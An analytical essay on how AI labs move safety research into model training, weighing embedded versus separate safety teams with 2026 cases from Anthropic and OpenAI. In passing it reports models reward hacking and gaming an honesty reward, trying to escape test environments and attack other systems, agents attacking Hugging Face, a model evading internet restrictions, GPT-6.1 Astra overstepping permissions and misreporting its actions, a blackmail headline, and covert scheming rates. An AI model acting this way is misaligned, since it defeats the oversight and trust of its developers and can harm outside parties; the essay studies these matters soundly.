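Even so, human reviewers dismissed some automated flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A reviewer who has just seen 20 false alarms has some reason to doubt the next flag. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing flags and expects that working more closely with the builders will make the monitors more accurate.

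Safety researchers also got research material from the connection. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

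The experiment is good evidence that bad environments can do serious harm. It did not test the effect of builders and safety researchers working together, because Anthropic had no comparable set of environments where they had worked apart. But a safety team without access to production environments could not have run the experiment, and a builder may take a warning more seriously after seeing the result.

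Sometimes a safety finding changed a model within days. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version. In its account, Anthropic doesn't identify who spotted the problem or who had the authority to discard the work, and another company would need to know both to copy the arrangement.

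### Deadlines that cross departments

Anthropic also uses what Roberts and Frohman would call a procedural bridge, which doesn't depend on one person to link teams. It publishes a list of dated safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls a "forcing function" because many of the goals require cooperation across departments and reporting lines.

The updates show that a public deadline makes a company explain a delay, but the company can still move people to more urgent work. Anthropic finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards well before the target date of 1 January 2027. But in May 2026 it postponed the deadline for two experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted the same resources for other security work. It also decided not to set a new goal on data retention, saying that other internal processes would advance the work.

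### Outside evaluators with desks

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators and giving them employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

Both companies had used outside testers before. OpenAI had supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined Anthropic's risk reports and its monitoring of internal agents several times since October 2025. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for this work, although the companies give it access and free use of their models. Embedding was supposed to let the evaluators see how a model was trained and talk to the people who trained it.

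Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The main exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

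METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require it to black out information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

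The METR team can't freely share what it learns with the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic is also wary of sharing its models' architecture because evaluators may work for other companies. The six evaluators have extensive contact with Anthropic's staff but restricted contact with their own colleagues, so they are boundary spanners whose contract prevents them from acting as full gatekeepers, at least until they publish.

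The evaluators' job is to judge Anthropic's risks and practices, whereas a transferred researcher's job is to get her result used. A good METR report might persuade Anthropic to change how it trains a model, but METR has no duty to help make the change.

### The researcher who dealt with METR

OpenAI already had something like an appointed liaison to outside evaluators. After the Hugging Face attack, it let METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, work from its offices for six days. Tomek Korbak, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, described himself as the company's main technical point of contact for the investigation.

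OpenAI dismissed Korbak around the start of October, days after it shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. It also dismissed two alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the same time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believed the real reason was that he had raised safety concerns.

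OpenAI rejects that account. In a 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Neither side has disclosed what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

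Whatever happened, the case shows that a liaison to outside investigators runs a risk that ABB and the pump company's liaison never faced. A liaison between two departments can usually pass on whatever he hears because both belong to the same firm, but a liaison to outside investigators has to decide many times a day whether a detail is necessary context or a trade secret. Without clear written rules on what may be shared, a cautious person will share less than the investigators need. Wang warned that the dismissals would have this effect on her remaining colleagues.

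### What OpenAI's evaluators can see

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Most of the details in the table come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical blog post by thezvi that quotes the company's terms at length. The table also includes Anthropic's arrangement with METR for comparison.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
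| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-level access; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't block publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second, broader assessment awaits agreement |
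| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work is the closest to a joint team. Its researchers will analyse a model's internals during training, and OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to fix problems. The other three mainly produce assessments.

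OpenAI gives the evaluators some but not all of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches its team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before talking substantively with them. Apollo also can't publish anything based on an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way.

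Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. People in a modern company presumably pass on much of their information informally in such messages. An engineer puzzled by a model's behaviour might ask about it on Slack weeks before anyone writes a document. An evaluator who sees only documents would learn of the problem late, or never, and wouldn't know which engineer to ask for.

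In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, compares the terms of METR's assignment with METR's proposal from October. METR wanted evaluators to have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

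OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. The company described the agreements as a first phase and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said they support its commitments under the White House accord.

By December 2026, OpenAI had matched Anthropic in bringing in outsiders, but not in giving them the access Altman had promised. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which signed up four organisations with different skills, while Anthropic had only one at its highest level. Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including who should pay them.

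### Constitutional classifiers

Some safety methods can be traced through public documents from research to a released model. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team published one of them, constitutional classifiers, in early 2025. The classifiers are separate models that check users' questions and the main model's answers. The researchers train them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers should allow a question about how vaccines work but block one about making a virus spread more easily.

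In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard called ASL-3. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes the standard as safeguards meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the roadmap, a key element of ASL-3 is protection at least as robust as the first constitutional classifiers. These documents suggest that the classifier method went from a paper to the company's leading model in about four months.

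That is fast, perhaps partly because of how the method is designed. A classifier sits around the main model, so the engineers who train that model don't have to change much. The inventor of the coating would likewise have had an easier time if she had invented a plastic sleeve that slipped over a finished seal.

Anthropic emphasizes procedure more than people. It believes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections required as models become more capable, helped departments coordinate on ASL-3. A product team that needs a safeguard before it can release a model has a strong reason to want the researchers' result. The roadmap does not specify who turned the research classifiers into a working product, or whether any researchers moved to a product team to do it.

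Researchers kept working on the classifiers after the transfer. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways to bypass its biological weapons classifiers, then set an automated system to the same task. The two were compared on eight questions against three generations of production classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, and took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. The classifiers' builders can therefore find weaknesses much faster, but an attacker with a similar system might be able to as well.

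### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024. The method changes the main model itself. Researchers train it to read a set of safety rules and reason about them before it answers or acts.

OpenAI later worked with Apollo Research to apply the method to models that hide what they are doing. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measured how often models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to their task. Training on rules against scheming cut the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent in a version of OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in a version of its o4-mini.

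These figures come from model versions trained for the experiment, so they don't show that the anti-scheming rules reached a product. OpenAI also warned that serious failures remained, and that the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

Authorship gives some clue to who worked on a method. Heidecke, Jain and Glaese, the three people at the centre of the July 2026 reorganisation, all co-wrote the paper that introduced deliberative alignment. The people who later ran OpenAI's safety work had therefore worked on the method more than a year before the reporting line changed.

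An author list doesn't show whether anyone on it helped use the method to train a released model, or whether the model team asked for the method or had to be persuaded. These two methods also can't show how often model teams adopt safety researchers' methods, since companies have little reason to publish the ones their model teams turned down.

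## How far do the industrial findings apply to safety teams?

The industrial findings apply fairly well to safety methods that a model team wants to use. They apply much less well when safety researchers find a reason to delay a release, because most studies of transfer in industry covered results that could make the receiving group's work cheaper or better.

### Universal methods, local training runs

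Katz and Tushman found that managers rated development projects higher if the projects had a gatekeeper, but rated research projects lower. They attributed this difference to whether the work was local or universal. Safety work during training is partly local and partly universal.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a list of practices for reinforcement learning and invited comments, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The list advised developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, and to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The work is universal at this level, because specialists at any AI company could understand and debate the list.

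Each group applies the list in its own way. Suppose a safety researcher says a model cheats whenever it passes the tests without doing the job, while the people who built the training environment count only runs in which it edits the tests. She tells them that the model cheats in 6 per cent of runs. They search their logs for edited tests, find them in 1 per cent of runs, and decide that her monitor raises false alarms. The pump engineers misunderstood "adhesion" in the same way.

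A model team therefore probably resembles Katz and Tushman's development projects. It could use a gatekeeper who reads the published research and knows how the team's graders work. But a gatekeeper has to talk to outsiders, and an engineer at an AI company can read almost anything but describe very little of her own work, so outsiders can't easily correct her if she misapplies their method.

### Contacts who install and contacts who explain

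The appointed liaisons that Nochur and Allen studied used the research centre's technologies but did not spread them. This is a serious problem when colleagues have to learn a technology before they can use it, as the pump engineers would have to learn to prepare a surface. But many safety methods are software. If the safety contact on a model team adds a monitor to the program that launches every training run, all her colleagues will be using it the next morning without having to learn how it works.

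Judgement doesn't spread this way. For example, Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags that monitors raised on flawed training environments. Someone had to show the reviewers which flags to take seriously, and Nochur and Allen's result suggests that an appointed contact may not do this.

Rewarding people for spreading methods might help. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, transparency, privacy or safety of AI systems. They report that some companies now include good documentation of model evaluations in these employees' performance targets. Documentation helps colleagues, so these targets reward at least part of the work of spreading a method. But practitioners worried that documentation could become a box-ticking exercise.

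Some of the people who link groups in these studies are not safety specialists. Designers and programme managers often coordinated the work, for example by turning users' reports about a language model into requests that engineers could act on. A company looking for a safety contact might do well to consider them, since they already talk to the groups involved.

### Old ties after a move

A safety researcher who joins a model team can probably keep in touch with her old group more easily than a researcher sent to a distant factory, because the two teams usually share offices and a messaging system. Reorganisation is a bigger threat to her contacts than distance.

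*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics for technology companies. They had lost relationships and knowledge they relied on because of frequent reorganisations. In Taylor's 1977 study, by contrast, the gatekeepers in one laboratory kept their role through five years of restructuring. A likely reason is that colleagues came to Taylor's gatekeepers with questions, while ethics staff had to persuade product managers to work with them and might have to start again with someone new after a reorganisation.

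OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly. Its Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, while Gerstberger found that newcomers need about two years to build contacts. A researcher on a one-year loan could also return to find that her team no longer exists.

Those outside ties may also help a safety researcher stay independent. A model team may listen to her more if it sees her as a member, as in Kane's experiment, but she may also start to treat the team's deadlines as her own. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because its newcomers brought a method for doing the task, whereas safety researchers sometimes give a team reason to stop work.

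### Results that the receiving group doesn't want

If the coating works, the pump division sells better pumps, so an engineer who rejects it because it was "not invented here" hurts his own division. But a model team may benefit from ignoring a reason to delay, at least until something goes wrong, and much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. Better communication can't fix this, because the team may already understand the warning.

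In the evidence on joint teams, Leonard-Barton and Sinha linked users' satisfaction partly to both sides' willingness to adapt. Adapting makes sense when engineers and safety researchers are repairing a training environment together. But if they are discussing how much deception is acceptable in a released model, adapting could mean lowering the standard. The model team's satisfaction is a poor measure here, since the team might be very satisfied with a safety test that never delays anything.

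The transfer rate can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose a safety team reports 20 problems in a year. Twelve are easy to fix, and the model team fixes 11 of them. The other eight would require a delay, and the model team fixes two. The transfer rate is 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent. The next year the safety team expects to lose most arguments about delays, so it reports only the 12 easy problems, and the model team again fixes 11. The rate rises to 92 per cent, although the company has fixed fewer problems and none of the serious ones.

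### Pollution control in the printed circuit industry

Factories have long had departments that constrain production. In *Innovation from differentiation*, King (1995) studied how printed circuit makers responded to changing water pollution rules. Organisation theorists expected managers to create a specialised department to shield the factory from outside changes, making the company slower to adapt. King found that managers did create pollution control departments to protect the existing process, but some of these departments did not act as shields, and King linked those departments to innovation.

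A department that only shields the factory might clean the waste water at the end of the pipe without changing the production line. Another might trace the copper in the water to a badly designed rinsing step and persuade the production staff to change it. AI companies use both approaches. Constitutional classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs, and deliberative alignment changes how the model is trained.

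King's result gives some reason to think that a separate safety team can still influence how a company builds its models. But pollution control staff were backed by law, so a factory that ignored them risked trouble with a regulator. AI safety teams often have to enforce rules that their own company wrote and can change. King's study is also about innovation, so it doesn't show that a pollution control department could shut down a production line against its managers' wishes.

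Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, summarise research by Bamberger and Mulligan, who recommended having both a privacy specialist to lead the work and people with privacy expertise inside the business units. A company that follows this advice doesn't have to choose between a central team and embedded staff. Corporate privacy staff also had outside support. Bamberger and Mulligan found that vague rules could give the specialists more power, because companies had to rely on their judgement.

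### Responsible-AI staff in product companies

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, when few companies had a settled way of handling responsible AI. More than half worked on it alone, and 11 were volunteers who did it on top of their official jobs. Several volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews.

The staff embedded in product teams are the closest match to embedded safety researchers. They often had to describe their achievements using the product team's usual measures, such as clicks, new users or the share of customers who left. Stopping a biased model from reaching customers may not improve any of these numbers and could make some worse. Several interviewees also said that managers listened to their concerns because of their own seniority, an advantage that a junior researcher who finds a problem wouldn't have.

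Ali and colleagues heard similar complaints a few years later. Product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but the companies were organised around launching products, and an ethics recommendation that might delay a launch was unlikely to be adopted. Without authority or resources from senior managers, ethics staff had to rely on persuasion, and they took a personal risk when they spoke up about possible harm. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80 per cent said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure is a share of auditors rather than of recommendations, so an auditor with one unimplemented recommendation out of 50 would count.

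Both interview studies are small, and neither used a random sample. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Frustrated employees may have been either more willing or more afraid to talk than others.

The field has become more professional since then. In studies published up to 2022, Deng and colleagues found that individual advocates usually started the work, and some developers discovered biases by accident. Studies published since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs and established procedures for testing fairness. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing different groups, although it still relies on their impressions.

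In finance, human resources and healthcare, where existing laws cover privacy and discrimination, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two included controlled experiments. The literature is therefore good at describing what embedded staff struggle with, but it can't show whether embedding them made products safer.

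Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic may have more influence than the people in these studies, since they develop methods that the companies use to train their main models. But some of their complaints are similar. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wrote that moving so quickly from launch to launch left too little room for care. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him describing "perpetual sprints". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson is one former employee, but his job gave him a close view of the launches.

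### The argument over independence

Supporters of embedding say it lets safety researchers influence a model before it is finished. Mark Chen gave this as a reason for putting OpenAI's safety teams under research. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an aidatumpoint post by a blogger who opposed the change, quotes Chen's memo as saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". Short cycles make a final check harder. Three weeks of testing are an eighth of a 24-week cycle but half of a six-week one, so managers will be under more pressure to cut the testing short. A researcher who finds a problem during training may be able to fix it before anyone has to argue about the release date.

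But people can ignore early advice as easily as late advice. The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed struggled to get their recommendations implemented even though they worked with friendly product teams. Early influence is most useful for problems that the model team is willing to fix.

Embedded researchers should also know more about the real system. Anthropic's experiment with flawed training environments, for example, depended on access to the ones it actually used. However, researchers can have access without reporting to the people who build the models, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. Sitting with the engineers still helps, since engineers may discuss a problem before anyone writes it down.

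The main argument against embedding, which critics made about OpenAI, is that it weakens the safety team's ability to stop a release. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. If the head of safety reports to an executive who is also responsible for finishing the model, that executive can settle a disagreement before anyone else hears about it.

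Defenders can reply that a separate team may have no more power. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team even though the team had its own leaders. Separation may therefore not be enough, but a separate team can at least take its objection to the chief executive without asking the research leaders first.

Critics also worry that embedded researchers depend on the people they are supposed to check. A researcher who delays a model may need its manager to approve her next raise. The company can avoid this by letting her sit with the model team while her home department decides her pay, as Bell Labs did with its branch laboratories in factories. Her home department will then see less of her work, so it needs some way to judge it. This arrangement protects her only partly, because both departments ultimately answer to the same chief executive.

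### Seating, reporting lines and authority

A company can decide separately where researchers sit, who evaluates them and what they can stop, though people often argue about embedding as if it were a single decision.

| Group | Where they work | Whom they answer to | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff interviewed by Rakova and colleagues | Product teams | Often managers who use product measures | Depended largely on seniority and personal ties |
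| OpenAI's safety teams since July 2026 | Unclear | Vice-president of research and safety | Company leaders make the final decision on releases |
| Anthropic's environment reviewers | Unclear | Unclear | Use of a flagged training environment until it passes |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic's offices | METR | Nothing, but METR can publish its findings |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI's premises | Their own organisations | Nothing, and OpenAI limits what some can publish |

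Sitting together mainly affects what researchers learn, while the reporting line affects what they can safely say. Neither gives them the power to stop a release, so the last column is especially important.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. In principle, this rule protects the public no matter who the safety teams report to, but someone still has to apply it. According to the blogger Goryachev, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more investigation. Company leaders then make the decision, and a board committee oversees them.

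The reporting line can still matter indirectly, because the advisory group needs evidence from the people who test the models. If a research executive discourages her staff from sending the group an awkward result, it may approve a release it would otherwise have questioned. Outside assessors are another source of evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes and rules on conflicts of interest, and a company could adapt some of these for its own embedded researchers.

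A company can also change its rules. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if it could no longer control what they could do, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). An internal safety team has little to rely on if the company removes the rule the team was enforcing.

In a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups recommended a stronger measure, a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule and that people at many levels could use, from individual employees to board members. This would solve the problem of leverage, but it could also stop many harmless releases. If 50 people each had a veto, and each independently objected to 2 per cent of safe models, they would block about 64 per cent of safe models. A small committee with members from outside the model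 team would block fewer safe models, though the company could influence it more easily.

### What the GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows

In late September 2026, less than three months after putting safety under research, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

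Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also described its own actions less accurately. It had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to encourage persistence without also encouraging a model to overstep its limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

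This is good evidence against the extreme claim that a company will never hold back a model once its safety teams report to research. Most critics claim only that such teams have less leverage, so that they would still win some arguments but fewer than a separate team would.

A single case is weak evidence of whether a safety team inside research works as well as a separate one. Suppose a separate team would stop 60 per cent of models that fail its tests, and we think a team inside research is equally likely to stop 60 per cent or only 30 per cent. If we then see the team inside research stop one failing model, the probability that it does as well as a separate team rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

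Even that shift is probably too large, because September 2026 was unusual. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when it had met new safety and security requirements. On 20 September another model got around restrictions on internet access during training, which led to a much wider pause. If almost any company would have been cautious in these circumstances, the chance of shelving the model might have been 90 per cent with a separate team and 80 per cent with a weaker team inside research. The same calculation would then raise your estimate only from 50 to 53 per cent.

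The decision may also have been easier than most because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. The product team had its own reasons to wait, as a pump division would if a new seal leaked. Earlier versions of Astra were already available, which probably made it easier to wait. A case in which customers loved a model and only the safety team wanted to hold it back would be a better test of the team's leverage.

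OpenAI's decision in August to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra may be closer to such a test, because the concern was that the model was too good at cyber attacks. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing its own model for that reason. But the decision also came soon after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had released the model by the end of September.

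Comparing these decisions with an earlier release doesn't show whether moving safety into research helped. Before the reorganisation, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, which one of its own safety researchers said could show "concerning forms of misaligned behaviors" when working as a coding agent. Afterwards, it shelved a model. But the two models' problems may have differed greatly in severity, and the Hugging Face attack happened between the release and the shelving.

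It is also unclear who made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether the research leaders had wanted to release it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as an example of how the company slows down when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The post described a safety review that each model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before moving from internal use to public release. To measure the safety team's leverage, an outsider would need to know how often its researchers objected at these reviews and how often the model went ahead anyway. Outsiders usually hear about an objection only when it succeeds or when the person who made it leaves the company.
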